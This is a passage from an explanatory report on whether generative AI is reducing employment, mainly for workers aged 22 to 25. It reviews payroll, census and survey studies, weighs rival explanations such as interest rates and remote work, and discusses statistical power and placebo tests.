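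The clerk ranks above the programmer on potential exposure to AI but below the programmer on current use. The clerk ranks first again on the share of use that is automation. Among real occupations, several clerical and office jobs also rank high on potential exposure but low on current use, according to a research review from Brookings.

### The payroll study

The most influential study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who revised it in August 2026. They used records from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time. About 30 percent of job titles were missing, and the economists filled in what they could from the same workers' other records.

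Across all ages, the sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

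The 19 percent gap can't be compared directly with the 13 and then 16 percent in earlier versions of the paper, because those figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, while the 19 percent is a simple comparison. By the simple comparison, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

The gap comes from hiring, which firms have cut more in exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones since 2022. Over the same period, young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave their employers, by at least as much as young workers in the least exposed jobs. Base pay has hardly diverged, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

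A gap of this size among young workers has little effect on total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7 percent of the jobs in a similar ADP sample of 4.6 million, and a little over half of those were in the two most exposed fifths. A difference of 21 percentage points in growth therefore amounts to roughly 41,000 jobs, or less than 1 percent of the sample's employment.

The type of AI use seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the separate effects of automation, augmentation and overall use. For workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10 percent lower employment. The figure was 4 percent at ages 26 to 30 and below 1 percent after 40. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This pattern would be expected if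 AI were replacing beginners and helping experienced staff, and an interest-rate shock would not obviously produce it. But both measures come from conversations with a single company's product, Claude, which also sorted the conversations into the two types.

### The monthly dashboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks a similar sample of 25,000 firms every month. From November 2022 to April 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 3.8 percent a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and grew 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed fifth. Across all ages, employment grew 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed fifth and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Compounded over the whole period, the figures for young workers imply a gap of about 18 percent, in line with the paper.

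The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated the dashboard on 21 October 2026 and added separate figures for women and men aged 22 to 25:

| Employment growth, percent a year | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, since November 2022 | −4.5 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Women, past year | −5.4 | −3.6 | 1.8 |
| Men, since November 2022 | −2.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Men, past year | −3.1 | 1.1 | 4.2 |

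In the past year, employment in the most exposed jobs fell faster than before, but the least exposed jobs also did worse. The gap between them therefore grew more slowly than it has on average since 2022, especially for women. Some of the recent decline in exposed jobs may come from a generally weaker job market for young workers.

The least exposed fifth of occupations is a shaky point of comparison, however. The lab gives every occupation equal weight when it forms the groups, so this fifth has only 6.4 percent of the sample's jobs, while the most exposed fifth has 38.3 percent. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, the least exposed fifth would contain only about 22,000 of them.

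About 65 percent of young women in the sample work in the two most exposed fifths, compared with about 51 percent of young men. The lab attributes most of the difference in AI's apparent effect on women and men to this gap in exposure, because women's employment grew more slowly than men's at every level of exposure.

### Education, employers and the choice of sample

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the result. For each adjustment, the table shows how many percentage points less employment grew for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth.

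| Adjustment | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for education removes at least half of the gap. With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, though the 95 percent interval for the 2018 sample runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3.

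It is hard to know whether to adjust for education. Language models are good at applying textbook knowledge, which is the main kind graduates have when they start work. If AI replaces that knowledge, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. But if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the unadjusted estimates would wrongly attribute that harm to AI. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. The economists treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range.

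Splitting jobs by workers' education gives some support to each side. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall and AI exposure made little difference, which suggests a problem that affected graduates generally. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and rose in the least exposed, a difference that education cannot explain.

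A stricter test compares jobs of different exposure inside the same firm in the same month. This removes anything that affects all of a firm's jobs equally, such as a fall in sales. In August 2025, the test showed that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs had fallen by about 11 percent. The economists later improved how they match job titles to occupations. With that change and data up to June 2026, the test showed a fall of about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. Employment in the second most exposed fifth fell by about 12 percent, slightly more than in the earlier estimate. With looser rules about which firms to include, the falls were about 7 percent in the most exposed fifth and 11 percent in the second, both statistically significant.

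These results still suggest that something happened to exposed young workers within firms. But the most exposed group no longer shows the largest fall, which is harder to explain if AI was the cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the sensitivity of these estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the fall AI caused.

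ADP's clients also differ from American employers in general. The sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees, too many manufacturers, and too few shops and restaurants. If exposed young people were finding work at start-ups instead, the sample would miss it. The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey of households, covers workers at all kinds of employers. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths, which could be due to chance, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data.

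The disagreement is concentrated in a few industries. In professional services, information and finance, both sources show young people's employment growing less in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones, by 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. In education, health and public administration, it grew about 25 points more in exposed jobs in the survey, but 7 points less in the payroll data. The Census Bureau changed its immigration estimates for the 2024 survey, which accounts for some of the difference. The 19 percent figure is therefore believable for white-collar industries but probably too high for the economy as a whole.

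### Evidence from other employment records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the government's linked wage records, so its results do not depend on one payroll company's clients. Because these records do not list occupations, Tucker compared industries within states. Tucker found that hires of people aged 22 to 24 fell in the most exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Employment of this age group in the most exposed fifth of industries fell 12 percent over the next ten quarters, mainly because of the fall in hiring.

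This is the best independent support for the payroll study, but the fall came suspiciously soon after ChatGPT's release. Few employers could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months. Even a year later, only about 4 percent of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. Firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, but a change in business conditions would also produce a quick fall.

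Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms that adopted generative AI with other firms, using the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. According to the summary of a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), junior employment at adopting firms fell sharply relative to other firms from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment changed little. Slower hiring accounted for most of the fall, as it did in the payroll data.

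But adopters may have been unusual in other ways. A firm that advertised for an AI specialist so early was probably more technology-minded than its competitors, and may have hired more juniors than it needed during the pandemic. If so, its junior employment might have fallen even without AI. The decline's start in early 2023 is hard to explain for the same reason as in Tucker's results.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that young Danish workers in exposed occupations had also lost ground, but just as much at firms that did not encourage staff to use AI as at firms that did. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites their conclusion that AI adoption is not the main driver of the decline in Denmark.

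The Danish study is the strongest evidence against the simple AI explanation, because a decline caused by employers' own use of AI should be larger where they encouraged that use. The study is not conclusive, since staff can use AI without encouragement and a firm can stop hiring because it expects to adopt AI later. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the firm's work, which may be why the Danish and American results differ.

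SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. But Meng and Chen cite research by Baird and colleagues that found a positive relationship between AI and entry-level hiring.

### Studies of all workers

Studies that include workers of all ages mostly find no clear effect. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, used the government's monthly household survey and found little relationship between AI exposure and employment. A follow-up study that adjusted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations reached the same conclusion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations, as Brookings reports, and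 the result was broadly the same for several exposure scores. Massenkoff and McCrory also found no clear decline in employment using their own observed-exposure score.

By contrast, Dominski and Lee, cited by Goldschlag, found in the same survey that exposure was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. But at the industry level, Johnston and Makridis found that greater exposure was associated with employment growth.

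The null results can be reconciled with the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no large effect for workers of all ages together, and the missing jobs among young workers are too few to change the total much. The household survey's margins of error are also wide enough that it could have missed a good deal of displacement.

Unemployment is an especially weak test of a hiring freeze because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never gets a first programming job is not counted as an unemployed programmer. If the graduate works in a café and then loses that job, they are counted as an unemployed café worker. Measured unemployment in exposed occupations could therefore stay low while new workers found it much harder to enter them.

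### Interest rates and declines before ChatGPT

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for AI-exposed jobs were already falling that year. They argue that higher rates fit the timing better than AI does. Brookings reports that Frank and colleagues reached similar results in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

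Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. Adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity also barely changes their estimate, as the table above shows.

This reply is weaker than it looks because the measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. The measure may be a poor guide to how an unusually fast rise in rates affected software firms or consultancies, and it does not distinguish between younger and older workers. Using a different method, Tucker estimated that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative employment losses by mid-2025, but found no evidence that it explained the rapid fall in hiring in the most exposed industries.

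Interest rates have since stabilised and then fallen, but the gap in the payroll data kept widening until at least June 2026, which counts against rates as the main cause.

In the same reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 when they compared jobs within the same firms, so other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier fall. A decline that started in 2024 is easier to attribute to AI than one that started in late 2022, because AI systems went from solving 4.4 percent of the problems in a standard software engineering test in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. But the estimate from comparing jobs within firms later proved sensitive to how the economists matched job titles.

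Their longer data, which begin in 2018, help show how much of the decline was a return to normal after the pandemic. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office work held up better in lockdowns. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

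If the decline were only a correction, it should have stopped in late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore think it has a more lasting cause, which could be AI, remote work or damage to education during the pandemic. This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but it doesn't show which lasting cause is responsible.

### Remote work

Remote work could have the same effect as AI on young workers. New employees learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose senior staff work from home may prefer to hire people who need less training. Language models can also help with many of the jobs that people can do from home.

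Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements to examine the share of new hires who were junior. The share fell in AI-exposed occupations, but the link with AI disappeared when they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data and got the opposite result. The figures below show the change in the junior share of hires from 2019 to 2025 for each standard deviation of exposure.

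| Percentage points | AI exposure | Remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Each estimated separately | −1.06 | −0.32 |
| Both estimated together | −1.52 | +0.59 |

The two teams used different data sources and defined junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler identified them by role, while the payroll study used age. A 35-year-old who changes career is junior by the first definition only. Until someone applies both definitions to the same workers, it will be hard to tell which result to believe.

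The timing of the decline in the payroll version also raises a problem for the AI explanation, separate from remote work. Between 2019 and 2022, the junior share in exposed occupations fell 0.48 points for each standard deviation of AI exposure. That was almost half of the fall by 2025, yet ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022.

Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks have fairly high AI exposure but can rarely work from home, so occupations like these help separate the two explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in such occupations, too, young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although it could still account for part of the decline in office jobs.

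### Pandemic over-hiring and the slowdown in hiring

Technology companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back. The cutbacks could look like an effect of AI because programmers are among the most exposed workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) confirms that employment in the industry expanded sharply in the early 2020s and has since softened, but only about one in ten young graduates works in technology. In the payroll data, leaving out computer occupations barely changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. These results also count against explaining the gap by a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive for American firms.

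Employers outside technology may also have over-hired. A bank or consultancy that took on too many graduates in 2021 would now have plenty of staff with a few years' experience. If few of them left, it would need fewer new graduates for several years, and employment of 22-to-25-year-olds could fall below its old level before recovering. This could last longer than a simple correction, so the 17-point fall below the 2018–19 level does not completely rule out over-hiring as an explanation.

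A general slowdown in hiring could also widen the gap, even if AI had no effect. People often enter unexposed jobs as teenagers and are already working when they turn 22. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so young people enter them at 22 or later. Suppose an exposed occupation and an unexposed one each employ 100 people aged 22 to 25, and 25 workers in each turn 26 every year. In the exposed occupation, employers replace all 25 by hiring graduates. In the unexposed one, 15 existing workers turn 22 each year, so employers hire only 10 new people. If all employers then cut hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by a fifth, the exposed occupation loses five young workers in a year and the unexposed one loses two.

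Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but find a similar divergence among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree, where the difference in starting age should matter less. They also find that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than this arithmetic would require. These are reasonable answers, though the sample of workers aged 18 to 21 is small and its employment figures are volatile.

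### What could identify AI as the cause

The payroll data, Tucker's records, the American résumés and the Danish study all show young workers falling behind in some form of AI-exposed work, so a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to explain the pattern. Their agreement does little to identify the cause, because exposed workers in all these datasets also tend to be graduates in office jobs. Remote work or a slump in graduate hiring would therefore affect them in every dataset. The American studies that distinguish hiring from departures mostly trace the fall to hiring, though a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

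More comparisons of the same kind will not solve this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, but they cannot do so with the payroll data because ADP removes the firms' identities. They compared states instead. The fall among the most exposed young workers was largest, at about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most. This mildly supports the AI explanation, but those states may also have more of the firms that over-hired during the pandemic.

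Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would not be enough either, because firms choose whether to adopt. A software company could, for example, solve that problem by offering an AI system to 1,000 randomly selected customers a year before offering it to 1,000 others. If the first group then hired fewer beginners than the second, AI would be the cause at those firms. The experiment could still miss effects on the wider economy, because firms with the system might win business from competitors, which would then cut their own hiring, or new firms might hire the people the first group did not.

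Another test is whether hiring falls in different jobs in the order that AI becomes able to do them. Suppose AI became able to do most junior programming work in 2024 and most junior bookkeeping work in 2026. If AI were the cause, hiring of junior programmers should fall about two years before hiring of junior bookkeepers. Higher interest rates or a return to the office would be unlikely to produce that sequence. Researchers would need to set the dates from tests of AI systems before looking at employment data, so that they couldn't choose whichever dates fit best.

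Either design would work best with monthly records of nearly all American jobs that included each worker's age, occupation and employer, along with a measure of how much each employer used AI, but no such dataset exists.

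## How much displacement could the data miss or wrongly suggest?

If every hour that American workers report saving with generative AI had turned into lost employment, the usual comparisons between occupations more and less exposed to AI would probably have missed it. These comparisons can also suggest displacement that AI did not cause. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, young workers fell behind in the same industries that are now considered exposed to AI.

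### How large an effect must be for a study to find it

Every estimate of AI's effect on employment contains chance variation, because surveys reach only some workers and occupations grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimate gives a 95 percent confidence interval. If researchers repeated a sound study many times with fresh data, about 95 percent of these intervals would contain the true effect. An estimate whose interval includes zero is called a null result.

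Meng and Chen, in the November 2026 version of their paper, compared employment growth across 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025, adjusting for wages and broad occupational group. Employment grew about 0.7 percent less (a coefficient of −0.0069) for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure. The standard error was 0.0076, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a shortfall of 2.2 percent to a gain of 0.8 percent. AI may have had no effect on employment, or a negative effect about three times as large as the estimate.

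Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power. Missing a real effect is called a false negative.

An estimate counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, about half of all estimates would fall below the threshold by chance, so a study would have only 50 percent power to detect it. For 80 percent power, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total. *Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) defines the minimum detectable effect as the smallest true impact that a study has a good chance of detecting.

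For Meng and Chen's occupations, 2.8 standard errors is about 2.1 percent of employment. If the true effect were the 0.7 percent they estimated, a study like theirs would have about a 15 percent chance of detecting it.

### What the null results leave open

A null result can still be informative if its interval excludes large effects. Meng and Chen test whether existing null results exclude the case in which all the time workers save with AI turns into lower employment.

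The figures for time come from a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Employed people used generative AI for 4.1 percent of their working hours in late 2024 and 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the time they saved rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent of total working hours (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). The survey asks people who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, and it counts non-users as saving nothing. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* cautions that such self-reports are approximate. About 164 million Americans work, so 2.2 percent of hours is roughly the working time of 3.5 million people.

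By early 2026, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours of work. If all of that saved time became lost employment, an occupation would lose 0.36 percent of its jobs for every 1 percent of working time spent with AI, which is Meng and Chen's benchmark.

They then used the government's household survey to re-estimate the Yale Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment grew about 1.3 percent more in the exposed occupations, with an interval from 5.0 percent less to 7.6 percent more. The paper's figures imply that workers in exposed occupations spent about 13 percentage points more of their time using AI. Dividing the employment difference by those 13 points gives the last column here:

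| | Employment in exposed occupations, relative to others | Percent of jobs lost per 1 percent of time spent with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | +1.3% | −0.10 (a gain) |
| Worst case within the interval | −5.0% | 0.39 |
| All saved time becomes lost employment | −4.6% | 0.36 |

The data do not exclude the benchmark of 0.36, because the worst case of 0.39 lies just beyond it. They don't support it either, since the best estimate is a small gain. A study with this much uncertainty would have about a 30 percent chance of detecting a 4.6 percent shortfall, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a shortfall of about 9 percent.

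The margin is narrow. One version of the calculation, which subtracts the trend from 2015 to 2019, originally excluded the benchmark. When Meng and Chen raised the number of simulated samples behind the interval from 499 to nearly two million, the worst case moved to 0.38 and the calculation no longer excluded the benchmark. They also re-estimated a different comparison, made by the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar. The new estimate leaves more room, with a worst case of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

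Losses on this scale would not necessarily have raised unemployment, because displaced workers may have moved to less exposed occupations or stopped looking for work. But if 3.5 million people had lost their jobs and were all still looking, the unemployment rate would be about two percentage points higher than without those losses. The rate was 4.0 percent in November, so it seems very unlikely that this happened.

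### How much more data would be needed

In the comparison of 686 occupations, the benchmark corresponds to a shortfall of 1.2 to 1.4 percent for each standard deviation of exposure, which is well inside the interval. Meng and Chen calculate that, if the estimate stayed the same, the standard error would have to shrink by 51 to 64 percent for the interval to exclude the benchmark.

Standard errors usually fall with the square root of the sample size, as in the formula in *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. Cutting the error by 51 percent would therefore take about four times as much data, and cutting it by 64 percent would take nearly eight times as much.

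Even that is optimistic, because the number of occupations is limited and much of the uncertainty comes from real differences in how fast they grow, which surveying more employers would not remove. Wider use of AI would help more. If workers saved twice as much time on average over the study period, the benchmark shortfall would double to between 2.4 and 2.8 percent, above the 2.1 percent that the study can already detect with 80 percent power.

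### Does exposure measure the use of AI?

Meng and Chen's calculation assumes that every occupation responds to AI at the same rate, that job losses in one occupation do not affect employment in others, and that employment trends would have been unrelated to exposure without AI. Its fourth assumption, that hours of AI use rise in proportion to exposure, is the most doubtful, and Meng and Chen's own evidence counts against it.

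Across 22 broad occupational groups, AI hours rose only about 23 percent as steeply as the assumption requires, with an interval from −9 to 56 percent. If the same were true of detailed occupations, workers in the exposed group would have spent about 3 percentage points more of their time with AI, not 13. The worst case would then be nearly five times the benchmark, and the null results would rule out very little.

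Some exposure scores explain about half of the variation in AI use between occupations, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which draws on a survey of nearly 14,000 workers. Among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, 16.8 percent use AI at work, compared with a predicted 61 percent. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49 percent use it, roughly double the prediction. In a typical occupation, some workers use AI but most do not.

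Misclassifying occupations by their AI use usually makes the measured effect too small. Suppose employment falls 4 percent in occupations that use AI heavily and does not change in an equally large group that doesn't. If the exposure scores put a quarter of each group in the wrong category, employment falls 3 percent in the "exposed" category and 1 percent in the other. The measured difference is 2 percentage points, half the true difference.

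The time-use survey also misses work that AI does in place of workers, because it asks workers about their own use of AI. If a company installs software that answers the calls its receptionists used to take, no worker reports any time saved. Only 7.6 percent of receptionists and information clerks say they use AI at work, but that figure doesn't show how many employers use AI in place of a receptionist. Displacement could therefore exceed Meng and Chen's benchmark, which covers only time saved by people who still have jobs.

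### What unemployment figures could miss

In their report for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect an increase of about one percentage point in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to workers with no exposure. They should therefore be able to detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", which would raise unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 percent.

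A steady stream of layoffs might go undetected, because most unemployed people soon find work or stop looking. Meng and Chen assume that 45 percent leave unemployment each month. At that rate, about 0.45 percent of the exposed workforce would have to become unemployed every month, or more than 5 percent a year, to keep the group's unemployment rate one point higher. AI could therefore push a few percent of exposed workers into unemployment every year without producing a detectable gap.

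The household survey can also miss declines in young workers' employment. Meng and Chen (2026) used it in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* to compare workers aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49. From November 2022 to June 2025, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 2 percent, relative to other occupations and older workers. The decline would have had to be about 11 percent for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

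This null result is consistent with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 15 percent gap by July 2025. A gap that widened steadily to 15 percent would have averaged about 7.5 percent over the period, which is within the survey's margin of error.

From July 2025 to September 2026, the survey shows a statistically significant decline of about 12 percent, even though the minimum detectable effect for those months is about 15 percent. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that an estimate needs to be only 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. The minimum detectable effect is larger, at 2.8 standard errors, because it is how big the true effect must be for 80 percent of studies to reach that threshold.

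### Testing many groups at once

Even if AI has no effect, a test at the usual 5 percent significance level produces a false alarm one time in twenty. A researcher who tests twenty unrelated groups will get one false alarm on average, and has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one.

Economists studying AI and jobs can run many different tests by varying the exposure score, the age group, the outcome and the starting date. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front*, for example, used five exposure measures and looked at job changes and exits from the labour force as well as employment. Using several measures guards against picking the one with the most striking result, but only if readers consider all the results together.

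The simplest correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, an estimate must be about 3.0 standard errors from zero to count as significant. This reduces false alarms but makes real displacement harder to detect, because the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.8 to about 3.9 standard errors.

The 12 percent decline in the household survey is the only significant result among Meng and Chen's six estimates, which cover two periods and three exposure scores. It is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, while a correction for six tests would require 2.6. They do not make this correction, though they warn that their intervals do not allow for multiple tests. The decline also shrinks to 2 percent, indistinguishable from zero, when they give every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight. The linked wage records give much stronger evidence,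 with a decline of about 15 percent by either method.

### Trends that began before AI

Researchers can check for older trends with a placebo test, which applies the same method to years when generative AI could not have had an effect. When Meng and Chen drop the adjustment for broad occupational groups, the 0.7 percent shortfall in exposed occupations becomes 2.7 percent and is clearly significant. But the same calculation for 2016 to 2019 gives a shortfall of 1.6 percent. Although this is not quite significant, more than half of the apparent effect of AI could be an older trend.

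In a second example, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of people claiming unemployment benefits by the number employed, for 22 occupational groups in each state. Workers in exposed occupations are normally 20 to 80 percent less likely to be claiming than those in unexposed ones. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025.

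In a statistical model that includes only what changed after ChatGPT's release, AI exposure has a large and highly significant estimated effect. The effect is no longer significant when Frank and colleagues also let interest rates affect exposed occupations differently from others. They found similar timing in 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, where graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gaps opened before late 2022.

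These results are good evidence that AI did not start the decline, but weaker evidence that interest rates caused it. Rates rose steeply only once in the period, so anything else that began to hurt office work in 2022 would fit the data about as well. Benefit claims also leave out people whom employers never hired.

### Young workers after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to the linked wage records from the two previous recessions and their aftermath. In 21 states, they compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, and the most exposed fifth of industries with the rest. The table converts their results to percentages.

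| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young workers' relative loss in exposed industries | 15% | 18% | 16% |

The relative loss is almost the same in all three periods. In 2001 the scores could not have measured exposure to language models, so they probably picked out industries that employ many graduates in office jobs. If firms in those industries respond to a slump by hiring fewer beginners, the slump could produce the pattern that economists now associate with AI.

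The recent decline, however, happened without a recession. Meng and Chen also examined 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019, leaving out the 2008–09 recession. In almost all of them, the result for young workers in exposed industries ranged from an 8 percent loss to a 9 percent gain. A 16 percent loss is therefore unusual outside a recession, although the 30 periods overlap so much that they amount to only about five separate ones.

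Meng and Chen also tested whether the loss follows AI exposure in particular by shuffling the exposure scores at random among industries and recalculating the gap 999 times. A gap as large as the real one almost never appeared when they shuffled scores across the whole economy, but it appeared about 12 percent of the time when they shuffled only within broad sectors, such as finance or manufacturing. Young workers clearly lost ground in the sectors where exposure is high, but there is only weak evidence that they lost more in the most exposed industries within each sector. A hiring slump concentrated in office-based sectors could explain this pattern as well as AI could.

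### Jobs at new firms appear late

Payroll data can also exaggerate displacement because they record job losses sooner than the jobs that replace them. When an established company cuts staff, its payroll falls at once. Someone who uses AI to start a business may work alone for a year or two before hiring anyone, and payroll statistics miss the business until then. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that this delay could cause payroll data to overstate job losses from AI for years. Both work for micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models.

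Their historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, American firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while all older firms together lost about 1 million. Part of this contrast follows from the definition, since a firm in its first year can only add jobs. The stronger evidence is that many of the jobs lasted. Each year's new firms still had about 80 percent of their original employment after five years, and by 1998 firms founded since 1978 accounted for 42 percent of payroll jobs.

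To test whether losses came first, Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries with different exposure to automation, which they measured using patents from the 1980s. The figures are changes in employment per standard deviation of exposure, as a percentage of the industry's 1978 employment, with standard errors in brackets.

| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms founded before 1977 | −5.0 (1.8) | −9.4 (6.6) |
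| Firms founded in 1977 or later | +0.8 (1.3) | +5.9 (7.2) |

The early losses at older firms are well established, but the later gains at new firms are not. The interval for the 1998 gain runs from a loss of about 8 percent to a gain of about 20 percent. Esposito and Zhang describe the evidence for the later gains as suggestive.

They therefore rely on a model to show how the delay could work. In the model, AI makes existing work cheaper and new products easier to start, but companies need time to expand sales and entrepreneurs need time to finish their products. The table shows how paid hours change when AI computing becomes 50 percent more efficient.

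| Scenario | Largest fall in paid hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden improvement | 4.6% | 3 |
| Improvement spread over seven years | 0.2% | 7 |
| Spread over seven years, new work recorded one year late on average | 0.6% | 8 |
| Spread over seven years, new work recorded three years late on average | 1.0% | 12 |

With a three-year delay, the recorded loss is more than four times the true loss, and the apparent recovery comes about five years late. The recovery itself depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the sudden case, paid hours have still not recovered after 25 years if people choose to work much less as they become richer.

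Some figures suggest that much new work falls outside payrolls. The number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Many of these businesses are part-time, and nothing in the count links them to AI. Some start-ups may also be missing from the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, although their results hold when they let firms enter and leave the sample.

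Esposito and Zhang also looked for effects of AI in 72 industries between late 2022 and early 2026. With each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI, job gains at new workplaces were higher by 0.2 percent of the industry's 2019 employment, and job losses at existing workplaces were higher by 1.1 percent. The net loss was about 0.9 percent, with a standard error of 1.0. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero.

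One would expect this flat result if AI had no effect on payrolls, but it also fits the model. Because AI use has spread gradually, the model predicts a national fall of only about 0.2 percent in paid hours. The industry comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 2.7 percent for each standard deviation of exposure. The data do count against the model's sudden version, which predicts a 4.6 percent fall that would have been obvious in the national payroll figures.

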